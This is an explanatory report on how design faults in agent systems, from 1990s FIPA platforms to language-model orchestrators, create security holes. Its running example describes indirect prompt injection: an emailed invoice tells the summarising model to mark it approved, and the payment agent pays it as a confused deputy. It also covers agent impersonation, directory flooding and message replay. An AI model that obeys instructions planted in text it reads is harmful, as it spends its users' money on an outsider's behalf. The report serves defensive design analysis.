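# Design faults in agent-oriented software and the security vulnerabilities they create in multi-agent systems

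## What agent-oriented software is and what counts as a design fault

Agent-oriented software consists of agents, which are programs that pursue goals, choose their own actions and exchange messages with one another. Researchers began building such systems in the 1980s. Since 2023, most new agents have been built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. With both kinds of agent, an outsider who gets control of one message may be able to steer every agent that acts on it, directly or indirectly. The weakness that lets the outsider in is often a decision the designers made before anyone wrote code, such as which agent may spend money and at whose request. A design fault is a flaw in the planned structure, permissions or communication of a system, and it remains even when the code does exactly what the designers planned.

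### The parts of an agent system

In *Agent orientation in software engineering*, a 2001 guide to the field, Weiß acknowledged that no definition of an agent was universally accepted, but gave one that most researchers could accept. An agent is a self-contained computer system that sits in some environment and can act there flexibly and on its own to meet its design objectives. Ordinary software objects mostly stay idle until another part of the program calls them, whereas an agent also decides when to act, with which partners, and whether to act at all. Weiß thought agents best suited to applications whose components the designers cannot all know in advance or fully control. In such applications it is also hard to tell whether a request is legitimate. Weiß also pointed readers to a 1998 catalogue of 24 pitfalls in agent development.

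An office assistant for companies might contain three agents. A mail reader opens and summarises incoming messages. A file agent finds, reads and saves documents on the company's drive. A payment agent can pay invoices from the company's bank account. Together they form a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide work and communicate. Another component, the orchestrator, decides which agent acts next. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices, the orchestrator has the mail reader find them, the file agent compare them with purchase orders, and the payment agent pay the ones that match.

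Each of the three is a sub-agent, an agent that carries out a task another agent hands to it. Handing over a task is called delegation, and authority often passes along with the task. Here, the employee's right to pay a bill passes through the orchestrator to the payment agent. Control flow is the order in which agents and tools run, together with whatever decides that order. In this assistant, the orchestrator's output decides the order, so an attacker who can shape that output can redirect the whole system. This attack is called control-flow hijacking.

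*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, lists 11 that their makers advertise as automating work across business functions such as personnel, sales and support.

### Two generations

In the 1990s and 2000s, programmers explicitly specified an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from the model's training and the text it is given, and cannot be inspected in the same way. The older agents also had formal languages for their messages. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, KQML and the Agent Communication Language of FIPA, a standards body for agent software. Both label each message with the kind of act it performs, such as making a request or stating a fact. An office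 assistant of that generation would have sent its payment agent a "request" message with the payee and the amount in fixed places. The payment agent would not have had to guess what the message meant, but the format would not have proved who sent it.

A language-model agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning a step, acting on the environment, and observing the outcome. The model does the planning, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. The model receives plain-language descriptions of its tools and writes a call that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. Messages from other agents usually reach the model as text too.

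La Malfa and colleagues object to agents communicating in free text because it is ambiguous. For example, the remark that a car is coming can be a piece of information or a warning to get out of the road. They also doubt that many of these systems should be called multi-agent, because developers mostly train the models individually to answer users, then rely on an orchestrator or a fixed workflow to make them cooperate. Wooldridge, who co-wrote that paper, is more positive in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026). He sees Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for research problems, as the team of cooperating experts that the field imagined decades ago. The label matters less for security than the fact that one central component reads free text from several sources and uses it to choose the next action.

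### How common delegation is in 2026

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examines a list of 70 public agent projects, frozen in March 2026. Of these, 49 support sub-agents in some form and 21 support only a single agent. Hu found them through repository searches, related papers and a review of widely discussed projects, so the count describes well-known public software rather than the whole market. A project can also support sub-agents that its users never switch on.

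Coding tools give firmer evidence that delegation is in everyday use. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) describe delegation as a default feature of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where it is recommended for searches over many files. Delegation can also save money, since an expensive model can hand routine reading to a cheaper one. There is less evidence of delegation outside coding tools. Reid and colleagues found that deliberately designed coordination between agents was still rare in August 2026, though they too observed coding agents starting their own workers. Delegation is therefore already routine for programmers, while an assistant like the one above, with its own payment agent, is closer to the most advanced systems that companies deploy.

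### Four sources of insecurity

Security engineers have long distinguished mistakes in code from mistakes in design. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, call the first bugs and the second flaws. Writing for the IEEE Computer Society, they drew on flaws that their own organisations had found. They argued that the industry looked for bugs and neglected flaws, although flaws had let attackers into many systems. Agent systems need two more categories, one for sound products that an administrator sets up badly and one for language models that misbehave inside sound code.

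| Source of insecurity | Example in the office assistant | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Design fault | The plan has the payment agent pay any invoice the orchestrator forwards, with no check on where the request began. | The plan |
| Coding error | The plan caps unapproved payments at 500 euros, but the program compares amounts as text, and "10000" sorts before "500". | A line of code |
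| Unsafe configuration | The file agent can work inside a single folder, but the administrator gives it the whole drive. | A setting |
| Weakness of the model | The mail reader has instructions only to summarise, but its model obeys a command that a stranger wrote in an email. | The model's training, as far as that goes |

As a rough test, a system has a design fault if an outsider could still get money out when the code has no errors and every setting is as the manual recommends. An outsider could do this with the payment agent in the first row.

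The last row is a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a language model reads so that the model will treat the text as an instruction. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker supplies the model's input, from an indirect form, in which an agent retrieves the text from a document, a search result or a tool's response. The indirect form is the greater worry for an office assistant, because anyone can send it an email.

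The underlying problem predates language models. In 2014, Arce and colleagues warned designers to keep data strictly separate from control instructions, because a program that mixes the two in one string may execute the data. They were thinking of attacks on databases, in which an outsider types part of a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent these attacks by passing the data through a separate, typed channel. A language model has no equally firm separation, because its instructions and the data it reads arrive as the same kind of text. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions in that data, but it cannot guarantee that the model never will.

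### Trust boundaries and least privilege

A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests should not be trusted without a check. In the office assistant, one such line runs between the outside world and the mail reader. A less obvious one runs between the mail reader and the orchestrator, because although the mail reader belongs to the company, its summary contains whatever strangers have written. Arce and colleagues advise designers to assume that data from an untrusted source is compromised until proven otherwise.

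In some designs, an agent cannot tell whether a request came from a person or a program. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework for building agents in which one agent calls another the same way it calls any tool, with no indication of who or what made the request. The paper counts this as simplicity, with some reason, because the framework needs no special machinery for coordination. But a payment agent built this way could not check requests from other agents more strictly than requests from the finance department.

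Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its current task needs. It dates from the 1970s and limits the damage when some other protection fails. Under this rule, the mail reader can open messages but cannot send or delete them, and the payment agent can access the bank account only while there is an invoice to pay. Delegation makes the rule easy to break. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between agents, includes a set of orchestration rules under which sub-agents inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. In an office assistant that follows these rules, a sub-agent that the orchestrator starts only to read one attachment could hold every permission the orchestrator has for the task.

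An unsafe default can be called a configuration error, because the administrator could have written a configuration file, or a design fault, because the designers chose what happens when there isn't one. Calling it a design fault is usually more useful, since many customers never change a default. The line between model weaknesses and design faults is blurred in a similar way. Designers can't be blamed for the particular sentence that fools a model, but developers have known for years that such sentences exist, so a design that lets one fooled model move money is itself faulty.

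### The confused deputy

Code and design can also be hard to separate. The standard illustration comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

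A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records. The customer had no right to access the file, but the compiler did and used that right on the customer's behalf.

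Hardy then considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files in its home directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct when written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence, although no line of it had changed. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. He therefore calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a component with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

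The staff first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without a capability for the billing records could not direct any output to them. Hardy was senior architect at a firm whose operating system used capabilities, so he had an interest in recommending them, but his diagnosis of the fault does not depend on the product.

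Safin and colleagues extend the problem to chains of agents, where a low-privilege agent that reads outside material passes information to a high-privilege agent that acts on it. In the office assistant, the mail reader cannot pay anyone. Suppose a stranger emails an invoice with a line telling automated readers to record it as approved by the finance director. If the mail reader's model complies, its summary lists the invoice as approved. The orchestrator forwards the summary to the payment agent, which pays the invoice because it is authorized to pay approved ones. Like the compiler, the payment agent has used its own authority to do what an outsider wanted.

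The modern case is harder because the mail reader rewrites what it reads. The compiler passed on the customer's file name unchanged, so the operating system at least received the suspicious name itself. The stranger's claim reaches the payment agent in the assistant's own words, with nothing to mark where it came from. Hardy's remedy still applies. An employee could issue a permission for one invoice, one payee and one amount, and the payment agent could refuse to act without it, whatever the summary contained. But somebody has to issue the permission, which removes some of the convenience for which the company bought the assistant.

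## The 1998 catalogue of mistakes in building agent systems

A system of many agents gives its designers many more chances to make mistakes than Hardy's compiler, which was a single program with one badly placed permission. In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1998) described the 24 mistakes they considered most common and most serious in agent projects, with advice on avoiding them where they had any.

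The two had spent a decade building agent systems, for uses ranging from industrial control to finding information on the internet. Their model project was ARCHON, a platform for making separate programs cooperate. *Using Archon to develop real-world DAI applications, part 1* (1996) describes each ARCHON agent as an application program and a layer that manages its interactions with other agents. Two of the ARCHON systems ran at the organisations they were built for, the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola and the physics laboratory CERN.

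Wooldridge and Jennings admitted that their justification "seems anecdotal" and that they had no easily falsifiable results. They did not say how many projects they had in mind, how many had made each mistake, or how many had avoided them all and failed anyway. Their catalogue is good evidence that experienced builders kept seeing these mistakes, but weak evidence of how common or harmful each one was. Other researchers later counted failures in language-model systems directly, classifying them in a taxonomy called MAST.

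They took the structure of the catalogue from a 1995 book on the pitfalls of object-oriented programming, and sorted the mistakes into seven categories.

| Category | Pitfalls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 2 | Overselling what agents can do |
| Management | 4 | Confusing a prototype with a finished system |
| Conceptual | 4 | Forgetting that the product is software |
| Analysis and design | 2 | Having agents work only one at a time |
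| Agent level | 4 | Using too much AI |
| Society level | 6 | Having too many agents |
| Implementation | 2 | Ignoring existing standards |

A year later, *Software Engineering with Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1999) cut the list to 18 pitfalls in six categories and added a case study of ADEPT, a system that prepared British Telecom's quotes for installing customers' networks. ADEPT represented each department in that process, and each person in the department, as an agent.

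Both versions are about projects that fail rather than systems that come under attack, so the attacks described below are this report's own inferences from the pitfalls.

### Neglecting ordinary engineering

In 1998 every agent project was something of an experiment, because no proven techniques existed. Wooldridge and Jennings saw teams plan in detail how their agents would cooperate but forget requirements, specification and testing. The projects then failed for reasons that had little to do with agents. Wooldridge and Jennings advised that almost any disciplined method was better than none, and that teams could use object-oriented methods until researchers developed design methods for agents.

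A team that skips requirements may never decide who is allowed to ask for what. In the office assistant, somebody has to write down that only finance staff can approve an invoice. If nobody does, the programmers and testers have no such rule to implement or check. An attacker's forged approval could then go through even though all the code works as planned.

Developers also forgot that agent systems are usually distributed, with parts running at the same time on different machines. Two agents may each wait forever for the other to finish, or both may change the same record at once. Wooldridge and Jennings told developers to plan for such problems and learn from researchers who had long studied them. An attacker could exploit the delay between one agent's check and another agent's action. Suppose a supplier sends the office assistant a link to an invoice that the supplier can still edit. The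 file agent checks the invoice, the supplier changes the bank account number, and the payment agent then opens the link and pays the new account. The designers could prevent this by having the payment agent use only the copy that the file agent checked.

The 1999 version changed "distributed" software to "multithreaded" software, which does several things at once, possibly on a single machine. The new wording still covers the invoice trick, but it no longer draws attention to the network between machines, where an outsider might read or forge messages.

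Timing still gets little attention. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly dealt with language-model agents acting asynchronously, although one reading list for the field has more than 1,400 papers. Most systems run their agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel. The 1998 catalogue lists running agents in strict sequence as a separate pitfall because it wastes the main advantage of having several agents. However, strict sequencing also gives an attacker fewer chances to change something while two agents are using it.

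The third mistake was to confuse prototypes with systems. Wooldridge and Jennings considered it fairly easy to build a few agents that do a semi-useful task, but far harder to build something reliable enough to use. They warned against the mistake but gave no procedure for avoiding it. Under a related pitfall, they pointed out that prototypes usually run on one computer, where a developer can watch and control everything from a single panel. The agents' messages never cross a network there, so the developer has little reason to check who sent them. If a company later moves a payment agent to its own server and nobody adds that check, anyone who can reach the server could request money from it.

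The 1999 version lists neither of these pitfalls, but its case study contains a remedy for both. Wooldridge and Jennings reported that the ADEPT team planned a fully distributed system from the start. This was expensive, and a significant share of the research and development went into tools for tracking events in the system. The same tools could help investigators trace an attack.

The literature review *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) describes current systems as used mainly for prototypes. But commercial coding tools are well past that stage, so any check their developers left out of a prototype now matters to ordinary users.

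### Using too much AI

Wooldridge and Jennings blamed the mistake of putting too much AI into agents on "feature envy". Developers read about agents that could learn, plan or communicate in natural language, and assumed that their own agents needed to do the same. They ended up with frameworks too overloaded with experimental techniques to be usable. Wooldridge and Jennings recommended starting with as little AI as possible and adding more as the system succeeded, a strategy the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called "useful first". ADEPT mostly fit this strategy. Its agents took partial plans from a stored library and used AI only to negotiate and to respond to unexpected events.

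Today's developers instead start with a language model that plans and converses. Each job they give to a model is another place where an attacker's text might work as an instruction. The office assistant's mail reader needs a model because suppliers word their invoices in countless ways. But ordinary code can compare the amount on an invoice with the amount on a purchase order, and no text in the invoice can make that code treat two different numbers as equal.

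La Malfa and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can build a safety mechanism that triggers predictably when a particular event occurs, but cannot guarantee that a language model will behave accordingly. They suggest having the model extract the details of a task from untidy text and a formal planner produce a plan guaranteed to achieve the goal. This would stop an email from rewriting the plan, but the email could still give the planner a false detail, such as the wrong payee.

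### Too many agents and too many channels

Even a few interacting agents can be hard to predict, and Wooldridge and Jennings thought that a system with more than about ten could become too complex to manage. One option was to put a coordinator agent in charge, but they considered this often impossible and usually undesirable. Many language-model systems now use such a coordinator, called an orchestrator. The other option was to restrict how agents interact, by giving them few channels and simple protocols, such as one request followed by one reply.

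The number of channels can grow quickly as agents are added. In a system of *n* agents, each agent could have a channel to *n* − 1 others. Each channel is shared by two agents, so the maximum is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The minimum is *n* − 1, because each agent after the first needs at least one channel to join the rest. Ten agents can therefore have between 9 and 45 channels, and twenty agents between 19 and 190.

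The minimum of *n* − 1 channels applies when all the agents have to be connected, directly or through others. Wooldridge and Jennings described it, slightly inaccurately, as the case where every agent can talk to just one other. Ten agents in separate pairs would fit that description with only five channels, but no message could get from one pair to another.

Going from 45 channels to 9 removes 80% of them, leaving fewer for an attacker to tamper with or a defender to watch, but every agent can still be reached. Suppose the office assistant grows to ten agents, with the orchestrator connected to each of the other nine. A false claim in the mail reader's summary can then pass through the orchestrator to the remaining eight. If the ten agents formed a chain instead, with the mail reader at one end, the claim would need nine steps to reach the other end. An agent along the way might leave the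 claim out, but the system couldn't be relied on to stop it that way.

Security therefore depends on what each channel can carry as well as on how many channels there are. The designers could limit the mail reader's channel to a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. It could then no longer carry a sentence claiming the finance director's approval. It could still carry a false amount, so another component would have to compare the amount with the purchase order.

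In 1999 Wooldridge and Jennings renamed this pitfall "Your agents interact too freely", dropping the channel formula but keeping the advice about simple protocols. ADEPT's designers had reduced interaction in two ways. Agents outside a group dealt with one representative rather than every member, which also gives designers an obvious place to check incoming requests. A single contract could also cover many uses of a service, so the customer-service agent could arrange 50 customer checks in one negotiation. This saves messages but fits badly with least privilege, because an impostor who won one contract could supply 50 false results.

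Wooldridge and Jennings also warned against having too few agents, each doing several unrelated jobs. Merging the mail reader with the payment agent would remove the channel between them, but the program that reads strangers' email would then have direct access to the bank account.

### Structure, infrastructure and standards

Some developers grouped agents as equals and assumed that the system needed no further organisation. Wooldridge and Jennings called such a system anarchic. They recommended structures such as close-knit teams, hierarchies, and intermediaries that act as the single point of contact for several agents. Their aim was to reduce complexity, improve efficiency and model the problem more accurately, but structure can also establish which agents have authority over others. The payment agent has no grounds for refusing a request from the mail reader if the two are equals, but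 in a hierarchy it could refuse requests from any agent that doesn't act for the finance department.

That refusal only works if the payment agent can tell who is asking. An attacker who can pose as the finance department's agent gets past a hierarchy easily. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that today's developers borrow roles, norms and organisational structures from the older research, and adds verified communication to the list.

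In 1998 developers had no widely used platform for agent systems. Almost every project that Wooldridge and Jennings had come across spent a significant part of its budget building its own tools for passing messages and monitoring agents. The developers often knew AI better than networks, and their tools were often too unreliable or badly designed to be of much use. Elsewhere in the catalogue, Wooldridge and Jennings recommend existing technology such as CORBA, a standard that lets programs on different machines work together. ADEPT ran on a commercial CORBA product. A team that writes its own message system has to protect it against forged senders, eavesdroppers and resent old messages, all of which AI specialists in a hurry could easily overlook.

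Developers now have plenty of ready-made infrastructure. A third of the open-source systems examined in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are frameworks for building multi-agent software, and many frameworks include orchestration and monitoring. Using a framework saves developers the work that used up budgets in 1998, but an insecure default in a popular one can end up in every system built with it. The study advises users to verify how agents use their tools and to set up explicit ways for agents to communicate.

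The last of these pitfalls was to ignore standards. Official ones barely existed in 1998, so developers often designed their own message formats, and agents from different organisations could not work together. Wooldridge and Jennings recommended KQML, which many projects already used. In 1999 they also recommended the programming language Java and mentioned that FIPA was developing a newer agent language. They acknowledged that ADEPT fell into this pitfall because it used no standard agent language, which limited its ability to work with other systems.

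Many outsiders can examine a public standard for security weaknesses, while perhaps only its designers ever examine a private format. But a standard also makes it easier for strangers' agents to connect, and if it omits a check, every system that follows it exactly will lack that check too.

### Why the catalogue leaves out security

None of the 24 pitfalls in the catalogue, or the 18 in its revision, concerns an attacker. No reason is given, but the catalogue excludes problems common to all software, and security may have been counted among them.

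Another explanation may be where agents ran at the time. Luck, McBurney and Preist (2003), in their survey *Agent Technology*, described the systems then in use as "closed". One team typically designed all the agents for one company, and the agents shared the same broad goals. Their example was the management of utility networks, which was also ARCHON's work at Iberdrola. *On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems* argues that security is simpler in a closed system because agents already know their partners' rights and credibility and only need to establish each other's identity. Agents in an open system also meet strangers, whose identity may reveal nothing about whether to trust them.

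This explanation is plausible, but ADEPT doesn't fit it perfectly. British Telecom paid outside organisations to vet its customers, and the design represented them as agents that negotiated with the customer-service agent. Wooldridge and Jennings did not discuss how that agent would know that a vetting result was genuine. A system can also be open when one organisation owns every agent, since strangers can email the office assistant.

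Other researchers were already working on agent security. In *Towards A Secure Agent Society*, presented at a workshop of the same conference, He and Sycara (1998) proposed a security architecture for agents and extensions to the agents' languages to make communication secure. In *Adding Security and Trust to Multi-Agent Systems*, Wong and Sycara (1999) suggested that an agent prove whom it acts for by showing that it knows a secret otherwise known only to that person or organisation. They also wanted to make the people who deploy agents liable for what the agents do. In a guide to mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers, the US standards institute NIST (1999) listed masquerading among the threats that one agent can pose to another.

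Security was thus a separate subject from everyday agent development. *Lecture 10*, the slides for Wooldridge's textbook, also separates the two, repeating the pitfalls without mentioning attackers and then discussing security under mobile agents. One slide raises the problem of how to tell when an action such as sending mail is harmless and when it is dangerous. The same problem arises for an agent that never leaves its own server, such as the payment agent.

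Luck and colleagues expected companies to keep wanting closed systems because open ones raise security concerns. They also predicted that from about 2003 more systems would cross company boundaries and use standard languages such as FIPA's. They wrote that open systems still needed considerable work on security.

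## FIPA agent platforms: a standard with no required identity check

FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was a non-profit association of companies and universities, founded in 1996, that wanted agents from different developers to work together. Its specifications set out how an agent registers, finds other agents and sends them messages, but did not require any agent to prove its identity. A platform could therefore follow the standard exactly and still accept requests from an impostor.

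Many developers relied on the standard. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) mentions a 2003 internet survey that found 80 projects using it. In the early 2000s, the Agentcities projects connected nearly 150 independent agent systems to an open test network.

### How a request travels

Poslad gives an example of a FIPA message in which a customer's agent asks a hotelier's agent to book a suite. The message begins with a performative, the word for the kind of act it performs, here "request". Other fields specify the sender, the receiver, the pattern the conversation should follow, and the language and vocabulary of the content, which contains the booking details.

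In its Agent Management Specification, FIPA (2000) requires every platform to have an Agent Management System (AMS) and a Directory Facilitator. The AMS registers agents and lists their names and addresses, like the white pages of a telephone book. The Directory Facilitator, or directory for short, lists the services that agents offer, like the yellow pages. Messages travel through another component, the Agent Communication Channel. On such platforms, the booking would go through these steps:

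1. The hotelier's agent registers with the AMS of its platform, which checks that no other agent there has the same name. Registration lets the agent send and receive messages.
2. The hotelier's agent adds a description of its booking service to the directory.
3. The customer's agent, on another platform, searches its own directory for a hotel. Directories can register with one another and pass searches on, so the answer can include the hotelier's agent and its address.
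4. The customer's agent puts the request in an envelope and hands it to its local channel. That channel forwards it to the channel on the hotelier's platform, which delivers it.
5. The hotelier's agent replies with an "agree" message and, once it has booked the suite, an "inform" message.

The FIPA (2000) message transport specification requires a message's envelope to state the recipient, the sender, the date and the format of the message inside. The channel has to read only the envelope. It uses the "from" field as a return address for errors and is not required to check that the name is true.

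### What an outsider could exploit

*Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms* (Poslad and Calisti, 2000) examines what the FIPA specifications assume without requiring checks. Poslad had helped develop FIPA-OS, an open-source platform based on the standard. Poslad and Calisti did not attack a running platform, so the faults they found are ones the standard allowed, and the developers of any one platform could have added their own checks.

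The most basic fault allowed impersonation. The AMS kept the record of agents' identities, but the standard neither defined nor required authentication, the process of checking that agents are who they claim to be. Poslad and Calisti thought a good time for an impostor to take over an agent's identity was just after the agent had crashed, before it recovered.

An attacker might not have to wait for a crash, because FIPA's specification lets one agent ask the AMS to terminate another. The AMS can refuse a requester that lacks the authority, but if it identifies the requester by the name in the message, an impostor can use the name of an authorized agent. The AMS may also give a departed agent's name to a new agent. If the office assistant's payment agent deregistered for maintenance, another agent could register under its name and receive requests meant for it, unless the AMS had its own rule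 against this.

FIPA's specification includes a sample dialogue in which an agent called "dummy" tries to change a meeting scheduler's directory entry, and the directory refuses the request as unauthorised. However, the directory identifies the sender only by the name dummy put in the message. If dummy had used the scheduler's name instead, the directory would have had no standard way to detect that it was false.

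The directory was also too open. Any agent registered with the AMS could list services in it, and Poslad and Calisti found that it gave providers' details to anyone who asked. Companies could not keep part of a directory private for selected trading partners. FIPA's specification allows a directory to restrict access but does not require it. It also states that the directory cannot guarantee the accuracy of what agents register, so a fraudster could list itself as a hotel. Agent cards, used in today's Agent2Agent protocol, are also self-descriptions. The FIPA standard did not specify how a directory should choose between several providers of the same service. If a directory favoured whichever registered first, an early fraudster could collect most of the requests.

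Poslad and Calisti also found no limit on the size, complexity or number of directory entries, and no penalty for excess. A malicious provider could register a description long enough to fill much of the directory's storage or slow down everyone's searches. A greedy or malicious agent could also use up the capacity of the message channel, so that other agents could not reach the services they needed.

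The last fault was in the meaning of the messages. FIPA defined each performative by what the sender believes and intends. For example, an agent should "inform" another of something only if it believes the statement is true. These definitions make a message's meaning precise only if agents are truthful. Poslad and Calisti accepted that FIPA could not force agents to be truthful, and thought it should not try. Poslad later called the assumption of sincerity unrealistic for online commerce, where a hotelier's agent might confirm a suite that the hotelier does not have. Wooldridge had argued that nobody could verify whether agents complied with these definitions.

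Poslad, drawing on work by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, also objected that the definitions cover the sender and the receiver but not the organisation they belong to. An agent may sincerely want a task done, and be able to hand it to another agent, without having the authority to do so. In the office assistant, a "request" from the mail reader would express what it wants the payment agent to do, but not whether the mail reader is entitled to ask. The payment agent could then become a confused deputy even though every message was sincere.

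### The obsolete security specification

FIPA (1998) had published a security specification as Part 10 of that year's set. It let an agent request protection for each message through fields on the envelope, such as "confidentiality high". The AMS would authenticate agents using cryptographic key pairs, and a new component, the Agent Platform Security Manager, would maintain the platform's security policies.

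Poslad and Calisti considered this design incomplete because it did not define how to manage the keys for some of its encryption. The AMS and the agent's owner both had to store keys, which gave an attacker two places to look for them. The design also depended on a system of authorities to vouch for the keys, and the complexity of that system could introduce further weaknesses. Poslad and Calisti noted that no one had reported using the design in a FIPA-based system.

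By August 2000, FIPA's catalogue listed the security specification as obsolete, with "None" as its replacement. The general management specification that FIPA (1998) issued in the same set also became obsolete, but FIPA replaced it. The replacement allows platforms to refuse unauthorised requests but includes no method for establishing who is making a request. FIPA also left security to "future versions" in its specification for agents that move between platforms.

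### Arguments for leaving security out

Poslad and Calisti suspected that the gap reflected a wider disagreement about whether a general agent standard should cover security. One argument for leaving it out was that security is so complex that only specialists, not agent developers, can build secure systems. They agreed that security calls for a different way of thinking, because engineers have to work out how to make things fail and then prevent those failures at a reasonable cost. They advised agent developers to draw on existing expertise in areas like network security. But the need for specialists is a reason to have them write the security part of a standard rather than omit it.

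Others argued that the infrastructure beneath the agents should handle security, so agents have no need to discuss it in their messages. Poslad and Calisti conceded that a private company network might be enough protection for agents that behave rationally. But they replied that agents aware of their own security could encrypt only the transactions that needed it, since encrypting everything took a lot of resources and not every partner supported encryption. Such agents might also report breaches more accurately.

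Another weakness of the infrastructure argument is that one machine can host several agents. If the office assistant's mail reader and orchestrator shared a server, the payment agent could use a secure connection to verify that a request came from that server, but not which of the two agents made it.

A third argument was that security needs differ too much between applications and platforms for a single architecture to suit them all. Some agents working together inside one company's network, for example, might need no extra security. Poslad and Calisti's proposed minimum partly answers this argument. The AMS and the directory would authenticate agents before letting them change entries, agents would authenticate both services, and a private channel would be available when needed. A hotel and a hospital would still set different rules about who may see what, but both need to know whether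 a directory entry's owner made a change to it.

### Signing the messages

Borselius and Mitchell, in *Securing FIPA agent communication*, found only one provision for security in the later message format, an optional envelope field called "encrypted". Platforms such as JADE and FIPA-OS did not support the email standard that defined how to use it. The format had no way to prove who had sent a message or that it was unaltered. The message inside the envelope had only one mandatory part, the performative, so it could be valid without naming its sender.

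One proposal was to use OpenPGP, an existing standard for protecting email. The sender signs a message with a private key that only it should hold, and the receiver checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The sender can also encrypt the message to keep outsiders from reading it.

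An agent could sign and encrypt everything inside the envelope without any change to FIPA's specifications, as long as the receiver could recognise such a message. The envelope would remain unsigned, so the receiver would have to rely on the signature and ignore the "from" field. Alternatively, the platform could handle the cryptography, which would keep the agents small and simple. FIPA would then have to extend the envelope and standardise how an agent tells its platform which keys and algorithms to use, and how the platform reports whether a signature was valid.

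Borselius and Mitchell assumed that a system for certifying public keys already existed, although they called its requirements for open agent systems a separate research topic. They also left open whether an agent or its platform should control the agent's key, and whether agents on one machine could share a key, because they wanted agents to be free to decide. But if the mail reader and the orchestrator shared a key, the payment agent still could not tell their requests apart.

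### What JADE-S added and what it left to developers

JADE (Java Agent Development Framework) is a toolkit for building agents that follow FIPA's standard. According to Poslad, by 2007 it was the only one of five open-source toolkits still active. An optional add-on, JADE-S, supplied much of what the standard lacked. Users had to log in, and each agent belonged to a user. The AMS issued every agent a signed certificate naming the agent and its owner. A policy file listed what each user's agents could do, and the platform refused everything else. Agents could also sign and encrypt their messages.

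Vila, Schuster and Riera (2007), in *Security for a Multi-Agent System based on JADE*, describe using the add-on in EUME, a teaching system at the University of Santiago de Compostela. Teachers and students used handheld computers to reach teaching services and classroom equipment such as projectors. The developers treated the agents on these devices as untrustworthy, because a user could rewrite them.

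By monitoring the network, the team found that JADE-S sent passwords in plain text. It could encrypt messages between agents, but not the commands that ran the platform, including logins, so an eavesdropper could have copied a teacher's password and logged in as that teacher. The team replaced the message encryption with secure connections between machines, adapting an existing JADE module so that only the central components needed certificates. They kept the JADE-S signatures, because without them an agent could fake a message's sender undetected. They also wrote a module to check passwords against a separate server, since the simplest option in JADE-S was a plain-text password file intended only for testing.

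Permissions were also too coarse. An agent that could send messages to the directory could use all of the directory's functions, including changing and removing entries. The team therefore added a Mediator agent between the users' agents and the rest of the system. Users' agents could send messages only to the Mediator, which checked whether the owner was a teacher or a student and then forwarded or refused the request. A teacher could also give a particular student temporary access to a service, for example to present some of the teacher's slides. The Mediator enforced a trust boundary and brought the system closer to least privilege.

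Finally, EUME's users needed to connect from home, but JADE's usual way of linking machines could not get through the university's firewall. An alternative called LEAP could, but it failed when combined with JADE-S, although the documentation described the two as compatible. The team had to find and fix several errors in the code.

This was one team's experience with what it called an early version of JADE-S, and the paper reports no attempt to break into the finished system. It is still good evidence against leaving security to the infrastructure and its specialists, because nine years after FIPA's security specification, developers of classroom software had to write a login module, an access-control agent and a new version of the encrypted connection themselves.

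### What cryptography cannot repair

Even without such gaps, cryptography would remove only some of the faults that Poslad and Calisti found.

| Fault | What signatures and encryption do | What else the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| One agent poses as another | Expose an impostor who lacks the private key | Safe storage of keys |
| An outsider reads or alters a message | Hide the content and reveal changes | Protection for the envelope |
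| The directory answers anyone | Establish who is asking | Rules on who may see which entries |
| Oversized entries fill the directory | Identify who registered them | Limits on size and number |
| One agent overloads the channel | Identify the sender, at some extra computing cost | A limit on each sender's traffic |
| An agent sends a false statement | Deliver the statement unchanged | Independent evidence that it is true |

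A signature also does not show that a message is new. Someone who copied a signed payment request could send it again, and the payment agent would pay twice unless it kept a record of the requests it had handled.

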